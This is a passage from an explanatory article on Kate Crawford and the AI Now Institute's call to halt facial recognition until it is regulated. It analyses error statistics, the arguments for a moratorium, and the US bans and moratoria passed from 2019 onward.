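# Kate Crawford and the Call to Halt Facial Recognition Until It Is Regulated

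## What Crawford and AI Now asked for

Kate Crawford is an Australian researcher who studies the social and political effects of artificial intelligence. She works at Microsoft Research, and in 2016 she and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, founded AI Now, which became a research institute at New York University. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first university centre to specialise in the social significance of AI. In August 2019, in a comment in the scientific journal *Nature*, Crawford called for a halt to facial recognition, the software that compares faces to establish who someone is, until governments regulate it. The institute's annual reports, which she wrote with many colleagues, called for strict regulation in December 2018 and for a suspension and a partial ban a year later.

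### The technology and the words for restricting it

Facial recognition is used for both verification and identification. Verification checks a claimed identity with a single comparison, as when a phone unlocks because the face at the camera is close enough to the one its owner enrolled. Identification looks for a name to put to an unknown face, as when police software compares a still from a shop's camera with every mugshot in a database and returns the closest candidates. Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false match, in which the system takes two different people for the same person. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens once in 100,000 comparisons, and that the man in the still is not in the database. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N mugshots is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N. That is about 10 per cent for 10,000 mugshots, and for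 a million a false match is practically certain. Police collections can be very large. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* lists mugshots, driver's licences and passport photos among their sources, along with private databases such as Clearview AI's, which holds more than ten billion images.

Affect recognition, also called emotion recognition, is software that is claimed to infer emotions or other inner states from the face or other bodily signals. The standard example is a job interview in which an applicant talks to a camera and software scores the performance. AI Now singled out the company HireVue, according to Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*, and a HireVue spokeswoman answered that the technology had helped many candidates by removing human bias from hiring. Kak (2020), in *Regulating Biometrics*, borrows a distinction from the historian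 Jane Caplan to describe a change in the question from "What person is that?" to "What type of person is that?" The interview example fits the second question, because the employer already knows who the applicant is.

AI Now nevertheless treats affect recognition as a subclass of facial recognition, and Whittaker has used the term even more broadly, to include detecting a face in a picture. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem by using "facial processing technology" as the umbrella term and distinguishing detection, analysis, and verification or identification within it. The definition determines how much a demand to halt "facial recognition" would cover.

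Regulation permits a technology and attaches conditions to its use. A moratorium suspends use until a set date or until stated conditions are met. A ban prohibits use with no built-in end, though lawmakers can repeal it. People used these terms loosely in 2019. The Appeal's *On facial recognition technology, can we regulate our way to safety*, for instance, called San Francisco's proposed ban a "complete moratorium". In a chapter of *Regulating Biometrics*, a compendium that AI Now published in September 2020, Jameson Spivack and Clare Garvie sorted American laws and bills by type and divided moratoria by how they end.

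| Type | What ends the restriction | Example from Spivack and Garvie |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Only repeal | San Francisco |
| Time-bound moratorium | A date | Springfield, Massachusetts: until 2025 |
| Directive moratorium | A further official step, such as a new statute | Massachusetts bill of 2019: until a statute expressly authorises use |
| Regulatory bill | Use continues under conditions | Washington State's law of March 2020 |

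Each way of ending a moratorium can go wrong. A Maryland bill would have stopped all use for one year and then lapsed automatically. Spivack and Garvie point out that if legislators let such a year pass without agreeing on rules, use resumes with no safeguards. A directive moratorium avoids this but depends on whoever has to act next, and a task force may lack authority, money or members from the communities concerned. They cite Washington's governor, Jay Inslee, who in 2020 removed a facial recognition task force from a regulatory bill because the budget did not fund it.

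### From regulation to a halt

The second of the 2018 report's ten recommendations dealt with facial and affect recognition. Whittaker and colleagues asked for "stringent regulation", by which they meant national laws with strong oversight, clear limits and public transparency. They also wanted communities to have a right to reject the technology, whether a public body or a private company deployed it. They did not consider public notice sufficient, and they set a high bar for consent. The right to reject was something like a local veto, so the 2018 position was not mild, but by default systems could keep running until a law or a community stopped them.

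Few people at that point disputed that facial recognition should be regulated. In the same month Microsoft, Crawford's employer, published a list of what a law should contain. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* summarises the list as full documentation, independent testing, human review of consequential decisions and guarantees against discrimination. The dispute that followed was about what should happen while lawmakers were still working on one.

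On 26 June 2019, AI Now was still not asking Congress for a halt to facial recognition. In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, Whittaker (2019) gave the House science committee four recommendations: impact assessments before anyone acquires an AI system, waivers of trade secrecy, disclosure of the systems behind decisions about consumers, and protection for whistleblowers. The hearing was about AI in general, so the omission is only weak evidence of the institute's view of facial recognition at the time, though it is consistent with that view hardening over the summer.

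Others had made similar calls earlier. IAPP's *U.S. must press pause on facial recognition tech* records Garvie's call in *The New York Times* for a national moratorium. GZERO Media (2019) reported on 27 August that a British parliamentary committee had called for a moratorium the month before, and that Bernie Sanders had just become the first 2020 presidential candidate to propose banning police use of the software.

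Crawford's comment appeared that same week. De Martin (2019), forwarding the link to a mailing list on 28 August, gave its title as *Halt the use of facial-recognition technology until it is regulated*. It also circulates under a softer title, which Muneeb, a doctoral student at IIT Delhi, uses in *A critique on Kate Crawford's "Regulate facial-recognition technology"*. Muneeb accepts the case for regulation but objects that Crawford dwells on the negatives and that such systems are essential in critical places. Muneeb would rather add transparency, for example by putting a judicial process behind the software's predictions. In their 2 October talk, *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI*, Crawford and Whittaker (2019) quote the comment's best-known line, that these systems are "dangerous when they fail, and harmful when they work". For the detailed argument, this account relies on AI Now's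 own reports, talks and testimony.

In the same talk, Crawford and Whittaker credited Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), among others, with earlier calls for severe limits. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) attributes lobbying on a Massachusetts law to "Kate Crawford at the ACLU". This is almost certainly a mistake for Crockford, so the passage is not good evidence of Crawford's influence on legislation.

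The demand took its full form in December in AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019), which opens with affect recognition. Regulators should ban it in important decisions about people's lives, such as who gets a job, what insurance costs, how much pain a patient is in or how well a pupil is doing. The ban would cover only such decisions, so a games company could presumably have gone on reading its players' faces. Until the ban existed, however, the institute wanted companies to stop deploying the technology altogether. AI Now Institute's *Researchers criticize AI software that predicts emotions* explains that the institute put affect recognition first because the science did not support the technology and there was still time to prevent wide adoption.

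For facial recognition in general, the AI Now Institute wanted a halt that would last "until the risks are fully studied and adequate regulations are in place". It asked both government and business to stop every use in "sensitive social and political contexts". These included surveillance, policing, education and employment, where it said the harm "cannot be remedied retroactively". It wanted lawmakers to add transparency requirements to the moratorium, so that researchers, policymakers and communities could work out how best to restrict the technology. It also wanted legal protections that would let the communities on whom others use the technology evaluate and refuse it, which carries over the right to reject from 2018. Separately, it urged states to copy the Illinois biometric privacy law, which lets individuals sue companies over unauthorised use of their biometric data, and to extend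 it to government.

It is hard to say how much of this is Crawford's. She comes first in the institute's suggested citation, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019), *AI Now 2019 Report*, but the sixteen names are in almost perfect alphabetical order, so her position is no evidence of who drafted which recommendation.

Whittaker took the demand to Congress on 15 January 2020, at a hearing of the House oversight committee. *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (Whittaker, 2020) repeated the December wording nearly verbatim but added that the regulations that would end the halt had to "center the communities most affected". Microsoft had meanwhile opposed the halt. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the only way to improve technology "is to use it", according to VentureBeat's *Calls for facial recognition moratorium highlight need for protection from surveillance tech*.

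### What the halt would cover

The title of the *Nature* comment covers facial recognition without qualification, while the December recommendation covers only its use in sensitive contexts and does not specify which contexts are sensitive.

The halt would clearly apply to a school entrance, since education is on the list. It would stop the system Crawford and Whittaker describe in Lockport, New York, which would have let the school district track any student or teacher at any time. Read literally, it would also stop a door that only checks a pupil's face against the photo on a school card, because the recommendation covers "all uses" and makes no exception for one-to-one comparison.

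It is harder to tell whether the moratorium covers an airport gate. The December recommendation does not list airports among its examples, though the word "including" leaves the list open. It also does not distinguish between a gate that checks a traveller against their passport and one that identifies them among all the passengers booked on the flight. A month later, Whittaker more or less settled the question in her testimony by listing the replacement of airline boarding passes among the technology's advances into "sensitive domains". She put time clocks at workplaces, keys to housing and the monitoring of children at summer camp in the same group. Read with her testimony, the moratorium covers the gate and many other uses outside police work.

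Unlocking one's own phone seems to fall outside the halt, because the owner chooses to do it and no employer, school or police force is involved. The same kind of verification can fall within the halt when it is used at work, since employment is on AI Now's list. Whittaker cites Uber's face check, which failed to recognise transgender drivers and locked them out of their accounts, so they could not work. Limiting the halt by context thus has an advantage over banning the software outright. San Francisco, for example, had to amend its ban so that city employees could use the face lock on their work phones, as Spivack and Garvie note.

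### What would end it

AI Now set two conditions, both of which had to be met. "Adequate regulations" can be tied to a visible event, the passage of a law, but the recommendation doesn't specify who judges whether the law is adequate. It lets the affected communities, who seem the natural judges, refuse particular deployments, but doesn't let them lift or prolong the general suspension. "Until the risks are fully studied" is vaguer still, because it comes with no test, date or judge, and research into a technology that keeps changing is never complete.

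Other proposals of the time were more specific. The Massachusetts bill of 2019, as Spivack and Garvie summarise it, specified what the authorising statute had to contain: who may use the systems and for what purposes, which uses are prohibited, and rules on data, audits and civil rights. A Washington State bill of the same year, which failed, would have set up a task force with members from heavily surveilled communities. It would also have required the attorney general to certify, based on independent testing, that the tools in use had no accuracy or bias problems. VentureBeat reported in January 2020 that the European Commission was considering a simple five-year pause. In Spivack and Garvie's terms, AI Now was asking for a directive moratorium, but it left most of the directions unspecified.

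AI Now may have set no test for ending the halt because the available tests measured accuracy. Raji and colleagues observed that several legislative proposals made such audits, including benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a condition for accreditation or for a moratorium, as though a good result could certify the technology as safe. Deborah Raji also co-wrote AI Now's 2019 report with fifteen others, and Whittaker warned Congress that weak standards could lead to "checkbox certification", with vendors declaring a product fair regardless of its use. If a halt rests on more than error rates, an accuracy benchmark is the wrong basis for ending it. But this does not explain why AI Now left the content of an adequate law so open when the Massachusetts bill had already shown how to specify it.

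Whether research could end the halt depends on the reason for halting. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a human rights organisation, finds that campaigners for bans usually give three reasons: inaccuracy, risks to human rights that no safeguard can mitigate, and a growing imbalance of power between institutions and the people they scan. Developers can measure and reduce inaccuracy. At the January hearing, the Republican congressman Mark Meadows predicted that false positives would disappear "within months" (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, 2020). Researchers can document an imbalance of power, but correcting it takes law. If no safeguard can mitigate a risk, more research will only confirm it, so a moratorium based on that risk is effectively a ban. Crawford's phrase about systems that are "harmful when they work" suggests the second and third reasons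 rather than inaccuracy, which fits poorly with a halt meant to last until the research is done.

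## The argument for halting facial recognition before regulating it

AI Now did not set out its case for a halt as premises and a conclusion, but its reports of 2018 and 2019 and Whittaker's testimony of January 2020 contain all the pieces. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Facial recognition systems make mistakes, and they make more of them about people who already face discrimination.
2. Even an accurate system strengthens police, employers and landlords against the people they watch.
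3. Nobody can adequately undo some of the resulting harm afterwards.
4. Existing law does not restrain use.
5. Therefore use should stop until a law that restrains it exists.

One can accept some of this and still reject the conclusion. Whittaker notes that Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, halted its deployment of facial recognition because it did not yet consider the technology reliable enough. Unreliability alone supports only a pause like Axon's, lasting until the product improves.

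### The Rekognition test

The best-known evidence of error in 2018 came from the ACLU's test of Rekognition, the system that Amazon was selling to police. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for the face of every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photos of other people.

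Whittaker and colleagues reported "an error rate of nearly 40%" for non-white members, against 5 per cent for white ones. This misreads the result. Snow wrote that nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. The actual rates follow from those two percentages, if Congress had its full 535 members:

| Group | Members | False matches | Rate |
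|---|---|---|---|
| People of colour | about 107 | about 11 | about 10% |
| White members | about 428 | about 17 | about 4% |
| All | 535 | 28 | 5.2% |

AI Now's 5 per cent for white members looks like the rate for Congress as a whole. Rekognition was therefore about two and a half times as likely to mismatch a member of colour as a white member, not eight times. The numbers are small, but if the software treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear in only one or two tests in a hundred.

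Amazon objected to the test's settings. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a confidence score and reports a match when the score passes a threshold, so a higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. According to Gizmodo, Amazon said that police should treat a match as only one part of an investigation and set the threshold at 99 per cent, and that the results were very different at that level. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of what Rekognition could do.

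It is less convincing as a defence of how police used the software. The only known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo that it set no threshold. According to POGO's *About Face*, the office's system returned the five most likely candidates, however low their scores. At least four of the five must be the wrong person, unless the database holds several photos of the same person. The sheriff's database was also much larger than the ACLU's, with at least 300,000 mugshots. At the error rate in the ACLU's test, a search of that size would return at least one false match nearly half the time.

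### The London figure

Whittaker also told Congress that eight police trials in London had "an average 96% error rate". The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained the figure from the Metropolitan Police under freedom of information law. Its *Campaigners urge Met to drop "disastrous" facial recognition* (2019) gives 96% as the share of matches that were wrong, which is very different from the share of passers-by the system misidentified.

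Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90 per cent of those 10 and falsely flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- share of alerts that are false: 100 / 109 ≈ 92 per cent

A campaigner could correctly say that 92 per cent of this system's alerts are wrong, and its vendor could correctly say that it is right about 99.9 per cent of the people it scans. The campaigner's figure depends heavily on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. If 1,000 of the passers-by were on it, the same software would produce 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the false share would fall to 10 per cent.

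Whittaker's label was misleading, but the number is still relevant because an officer who stops someone based on an alert needs to know how often alerts are right. During one deployment, Big Brother Watch saw plainclothes police stop and fingerprint a 14-year-old Black child in school uniform after a false match. Big Brother Watch's *MPs and rights groups call for "urgent stop" to facial recognition surveillance* (2019) reports that the independent review commissioned by the Metropolitan Police found a somewhat lower share, 81 per cent across the trials.

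### Error rates and wrongful arrests now

Live scanning in London has since become far more accurate. The Metropolitan Police recently recorded 10 false alerts in 3.1 million faces, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. At that rate, the crowd of 100,000 above would produce about a third of a false alert on average, alongside nine true ones. The 96 per cent figure describes older software. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people or members of other ethnic minorities, but ten cases are too few to establish a rate, and the proportion is hard to interpret without knowing the ethnic makeup of the people scanned.

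Differences in error rates between groups have proved harder to remove than errors in general. NIST, the US standards institute, found in 2019 that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, and the size of the difference depended on the algorithm, the application and the data. The industry replied that when error rates are very low, the absolute difference between groups is small even if one rate is many times the other. The Security Industry Association (2020) pointed to false match rates below 1 per cent despite the differences. It cited a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, whose title describes the best algorithms as "Neither Racist Nor Sexist".

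That answer works better for verification than for identification, where small error rates add up over many comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that differences between groups can grow in the same way when software runs a search as a long series of one-to-one comparisons. It also explains that better cameras would not solve the problem, because poor lighting mostly causes missed matches, whereas false matches come mainly from anatomically similar faces and occur even in pristine photos. An algorithm can be worse at telling members of one group apart if its developers trained it on too few faces from that group.

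The newest NIST results are consistent with this. In August, Singal (2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*) reported that vendors' identification systems were getting closer in accuracy. A month later, Singal (2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*) found that differences between demographic groups persisted in verification.

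British police run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software, and the government's *Summary* (2025) of the results reports that at the setting police use, it returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person was in the database. The laboratory also found that at a lower setting, searches for people who were not in the database still produced a candidate in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, according to the report in the AI Incident Database.

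The Home Office's software was old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the vendor as saying that later versions had greatly reduced the bias, and the Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, which covers a different product used for live scanning, reports no statistically significant differences at two of the three thresholds studied, but does not report the same for the lowest. Good software therefore seems to be available, at least at strict settings, but police do not always buy it or choose those settings.

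Police also do not always treat a result as a lead. In October 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) described arrests in Florida in which officers treated the software's candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of investigating independently. Nobody knows how many such arrests there have been across the United States, because the use of the software may not come to light. Whittaker cites the case of Willie Allen Lynch, whom Florida police identified from a phone picture through a very low-confidence match. His defence was not told of the match at trial, although it might have raised reasonable doubt.

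### Power, and what police gain from it

Improving the software does not affect the second premise. Whittaker's example is Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised housing complex in Brooklyn where the landlord wanted to replace key fobs with face scanners. The tenants, many of them Black or Latino women, objected that such systems make more mistakes about people like them and that the landlord had already used video footage to harass and monitor tenants. A flawless scanner would resolve the first complaint but worsen the second. Whittaker quotes the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who calls the technology "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

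One objection to a halt is that some of the people police watch have committed crimes. Sarah Jones, the British policing minister, has called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching. The Home Office argues that it finds suspects faster and can identify missing or dead people when other methods would fail. Victims of crime and the families of missing children would lose these benefits under a halt, and they have no more power than the tenants in Brooklyn.

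A halt would deprive police of whatever benefit facial recognition brings, and the size of that benefit is uncertain. In Washington County, more than 150 officers ran over a thousand searches in a year and credited the system with dozens of arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. Those arrests are a real result, but the count doesn't show how many led to convictions or how many of those people the police would have caught anyway. There is less evidence of benefit from live scanning. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. Police in Western Australia say that their trial, with 900,000 scans in three months, brought a "tangible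 increase in community safety" (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*). None of these figures comes from a comparison of similar places or periods with and without the cameras, which researchers would need to measure an effect on crime.

The benefits look most solid for searches that start from a crime and a photo of a suspect. The fear of control is strongest for live cameras, which scan everyone who passes. A halt on both would lose the most benefit from photo searches, where that fear is weakest. But photo searches also led to Lynch's arrest and produced the unequal results in the British database, so AI Now has reason to include them in the halt, though more because of errors than because of concerns about power.

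### Harm that cannot be undone

In her testimony, Whittaker wrote of consequences that "cannot be adequately remedied retroactively". The word "adequately" makes the claim more plausible, since a court can free someone after a wrongful arrest and award money, which is a remedy, if a poor one. The damage seems harder to repair when a company leaks face data, because people cannot change their faces as they would a password. Whittaker adds that harm to a whole community is especially hard to put right, and that facial recognition is very difficult to dismantle once it is in place. Her example involves ordinary cameras, which San Diego put on street lamps to study traffic and parking. The data proved of little use for that, and police then used the footage in more than 140 cases without any oversight.

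But a halt can also do irreversible harm. If police fail to find a kidnapped child because they may not run a search, no later law will undo that. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot justify a halt, and AI Now must also argue that use is harder to reverse than a pause. This claim has some merit, because a legislature can end a suspension in a day, while agencies that have bought a system, trained staff and come to rely on it will resist giving it up.

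British police provide an example of that resistance. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office eventually bought a new algorithm. Authorities can therefore correct a system in use, but the effects of its earlier mistakes are hard to find and repair.

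### Whether rules can come later

Whittaker and colleagues pointed out that in 2018 the United States had no federal law setting standards or limits for facial recognition. The Illinois privacy law offered limited protection, because plaintiffs first have to prove that someone used the technology on them, which is difficult when its use is secret. Whittaker did not think consent would be enough protection either, because anyone who refused a scan might lose access to an airport, a concert or a school.

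Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted regulation without a halt, arguing that technology improves only through use. Whittaker's testimony gives his argument some support. Citing a survey of more than a hundred test datasets, she argues that benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in real conditions. If she is right, somebody has to study the systems in the field. But researchers could do that in supervised trials with volunteers, without police searching for suspects or landlords scanning tenants in the meantime.

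Britain shows what can happen when police use facial recognition before it is regulated. Police there began searching custody photos by face in 2013 and testing live cameras in London in 2016. Researchers from the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project observed the last six of the ten London trials. They found no legitimate legal basis for the trials and thought it "highly possible" that a court would rule them unlawful, according to Big Brother Watch's *Damning independent report on Metropolitan Police facial recognition* (2019). In January 2026, more than a decade after police began using the technology, the government was still consulting on a legal framework. In a response to that consultation, Gikay (2026) recommended a law that would regulate each biometric technology in proportion to its benefits and risks, a reasonable version of Smith's approach.

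Oversight under the existing rules was weak in the interim. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias in the national database until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Two police and crime commissioners, speaking for the APCC, their national association, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". This supports AI Now's premise about the law, but it is weaker support for a halt, since nobody can say whether Parliament would have legislated sooner if the searches had stopped. The government also commissioned the tests that exposed the bias, and acted on the results, while the searches continued.

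### Which law could justify lifting the halt

Others thought AI Now's demand was too weak. Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger, whom Whittaker and colleagues quote, call facial recognition a "tool for oppression" perfectly suited to authoritarian government, and they want an outright and permanent ban. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future wants the same. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) writes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, considers the technology too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is accurate.

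Whittaker nearly agrees. She calls facial recognition an "existential threat to democracy and liberty" and insists that research must leave room for "no" as an answer. If more accurate systems are more oppressive, every technical improvement makes the halt harder to justify lifting. It is not obvious what law could change this.

How oppressive facial recognition is does not depend on accuracy alone. A detective could run error-free software on one photograph in a murder case, with a judge's permission. The same software could run on every street camera and keep a permanent record of where each person went, and only that use would let the police follow everyone. A law could therefore justify lifting the halt by limiting who may search for whom, why, and how long they may keep the results. In 2018, Whittaker and colleagues had proposed one such limit, a ban on linking private and government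 databases, in addition to the communities' right to reject the technology. A statute could plausibly be enough for the detective's search, but it is hard to think of a limit that would leave much of the street-camera system in place, so a moratorium on that system is in effect a ban.

Supporters of a permanent ban can reply that such limits do not last, citing San Diego's street lamps or the British forces that pressed for the less accurate setting because it gave them more suspects. Neither case shows police breaking a statute that clearly forbade what they did, so neither proves that a strict law would fail. But both show police pushing the use of a tool further when no law clearly prevents it, and a moratorium is preferable to a ban only if legislators can write limits that withstand that pressure.

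## Bans and moratoria in American cities and states

San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition on 14 May 2019, more than three months before Crawford's comment appeared in *Nature*, so the comment cannot have caused that ban. Even when a law followed AI Now's recommendations, timing alone does not show that the institute influenced it. The best evidence would be that a legislator cited the institute or heard one of its researchers, and that the law's text matches what the institute recommended. A matching text is weak evidence if other groups could equally have inspired it, and by 2019 many groups wanted police to stop using the technology.

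AI Now was active early enough to have influenced the first bans. In May 2018 it joined the ACLU and more than thirty other organisations in asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments. Its 2018 report came out about eight weeks before Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, introduced the city's ban. But AI Now was one of many signatories to the Amazon request, while the ACLU had uncovered the company's sales to police and led the campaign.

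### The first bans

Peskin called facial recognition "uniquely dangerous" and pointed to the ACLU's Rekognition test and the tracking of Uighurs in western China, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019). *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the ordinance to a review of city policy that began with the false arrest of Denise Green, whom police had stopped because of a licence plate reader's mistake. Brian Hofer, a lawyer who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, helped write the ban using the ACLU's model for public control of police surveillance.

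San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the ban by 8 votes to 1. VentureBeat quoted six people in a long report on the vote, from Hofer to the head of a company that sells the software to police, and none of them came from AI Now. Two days later, AI Now Institute's *San Francisco banned facial recognition tech. Here’s why other cities should too* (2019) quoted a press article that used the institute's research to argue that even unbiased software could do harm. So journalists were using AI Now's work to explain the ban, which may have helped campaigns elsewhere, but this is not evidence of what persuaded San Francisco's supervisors.

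Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June. Its council voted 11 to 0 for an ordinance that likened facial recognition to making everyone display a photo identity card at all times, according to VentureBeat's *Boston suburb bans facial recognition software*. Nine of the eleven councillors had sponsored it. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts welcomed the vote in the ACLU's *Somerville Becomes First East Coast City to Ban Government Use*.

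Oakland's council voted in July on an ordinance that Hofer's commission had written, according to VentureBeat's *A growing chorus of experts agrees facial recognition systems must be regulated*. Rebecca Kaplan, the council president, argued in a memo that the technology was often inaccurate, invasive and open to abuse by government, Media Alliance's *Oakland Becomes Third U.S. City to Ban Facial Recognition* (2019) reports. Her evidence on accuracy included a study of Rekognition by Joy Buolamwini of MIT, according to Biometric Update's *Oakland moves closer to banning local agency use of facial recognition*. The study tested whether software could tell women from men, not whether it could match faces, so it was only indirect evidence about police searches. Buolamwini's co-author, Deborah Raji, worked with AI Now after the study.

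Two more cities were already considering bans before Crawford's comment, so it did not prompt either measure, though it may have helped them pass. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was due to take up its measure on 30 July, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Cambridge to take up face surveillance ban*. Berkeley was considering a ban by the middle of July, when CNN (2019) reported that the sponsor, Kate Harrison, was worried about misidentification.

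There is better evidence that the ACLU influenced legislation. In August 2019 it repeated its Rekognition test on California's state legislators, and the software falsely matched 26 of them to arrest photos. One of them was Phil Ting, who had already written a bill against facial recognition in police body cameras. The ACLU had supported the bill before the test, and Ting cited the result to argue for it while it was pending. The governor signed it that October as a three-year moratorium.

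### What the laws forbid

The laws differ most in whom they restrict. San Francisco and Oakland restricted their own governments but not businesses. Nextgov's *Can the Bay Area Rein In the Surveillance Tools It Created?* (2019) points out that private landlords could still install the technology under Oakland's measure.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | City departments, including police | Bans acquisition and use, with narrow exceptions | No end date |
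| California, 2019 | Police | Suspends use with body cameras | 1 January 2023 |
| Portland, Oregon, 2020 | City bureaus, and businesses in places open to the public | Bans most use | No end date |
| Massachusetts, 2020 | Police | Requires a court order for most searches | No end date |
| Baltimore, 2021 | Residents, businesses and city agencies other than the police | Suspends most use | 31 December 2022 |

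Only the California and Baltimore laws are moratoria. San Francisco and Portland passed bans, and Massachusetts passed a regulatory law.

Portland comes closest to meeting AI Now's demand that both government and business halt facial recognition. Its council passed two ordinances in September 2020, and the one on businesses took effect the following January. It covers shops and restaurants but not workplaces that are closed to the public, and it lets people use facial recognition to unlock their own devices. City officials had made the plan public by early December 2019, shortly before AI Now's annual report, so only Crawford's earlier comment could have inspired it, though no known citation or meeting confirms that it did.

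Massachusetts regulated police facial recognition searches without halting them first. In December 2020 the legislature passed a near-total ban on police use, but Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign it, and they compromised. Officers now generally need a court order, except in emergencies, and must send their request to the state police, the state's motor vehicle registry or the FBI instead of running their own software. Crockford was a leading advocate of the original restrictions. The compromise is close to what Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted, which was to write rules while use continued. It is also some evidence for AI Now's position that use should stop first, since legislators might have had more leverage over Baker if police had already stopped.

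### How the moratoria ended

Baltimore's moratorium expired a day before California's restriction on facial recognition in body cameras, which the legislature did not renew. Neither the city nor the state had permanent rules ready. Spivack and Garvie had warned of this weakness in moratoria with fixed end dates. Baltimore's council also could not bind the city's police department, which the state then controlled, so police could keep running facial recognition searches during the year and a half that the city restricted shops' use of the technology.

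Virginia avoided a lapse by barring local police, from July 2021, from buying or using facial recognition unless a state statute expressly authorised it. The legislature passed such a statute in 2022, ending the restriction after a year. The new law allowed only software that had scored at least 98 per cent for true matches in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. It also limited the purposes for which police could search. In form, Virginia did what the title of Crawford's comment asks, halting use until it had regulation, though it is often cited as a state that loosened its ban. It is less clear whether the regulation was "adequate", since it relied partly on the kind of accuracy benchmark that Raji and colleagues had criticised.

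The outcome of New York State's moratorium on biometric technology in schools was more favorable to AI Now's position. After the Lockport district installed its cameras, the state legislature suspended such systems in 2020 and ordered a study. The state's technology office published the study in August 2023, and a month later the education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools but let districts decide on other biometrics. AI Now's condition was that the risks be "fully studied," and New York made it workable by naming who would do the study and who would then decide.

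AI Now is connected to the New York case through the compendium that Kak edited, in which Stefanie Coyle of the New York Civil Liberties Union and Rashida Richardson, who had directed AI Now's policy research, wrote about the community's response to face surveillance in schools. But state assembly member Monica Wallace had introduced the bill in 2019, months before AI Now called for a moratorium. The parents and civil liberties lawyers who fought the Lockport system deserve more credit for the result than AI Now does.

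### Amazon's pause

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. Microsoft refused to sell the technology to police until there was a national law, and IBM left the business, according to Axios' *Bill would ban police use of face recognition* (2020). Microsoft's position was close to Crawford's, though narrower. Smith had argued against a halt five months earlier.

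There is stronger evidence that AI Now influenced Amazon and Microsoft than that it influenced the city bans. It had asked Amazon to end sales to governments two years earlier, and Crawford worked for Microsoft. But neither company credited AI Now, and the ACLU and the other signatories had made the same request. Buolamwini and Raji's study had also embarrassed Amazon in public, and the protests explain the timing better than any report.

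Congress passed no such law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its pause on police use until further notice. The pause applied only to police, and it did not stop them from buying from other vendors, such as Clearview AI. In December 2025, Amazon's Ring brought facial recognition to its video doorbells, according to a TechCrunch report listed on the New York campaign website Ban the Scan, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*.

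### Whether the bans held

The New Orleans city council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 but repealed much of the ban in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime. It voted to let officers request searches for particular suspects in investigations of violent offences. Officers then went beyond the new rules. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that a private non-profit, Project NOLA, had been scanning faces with a network of more than 200 cameras and sending live alerts to officers' phones. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts in April.

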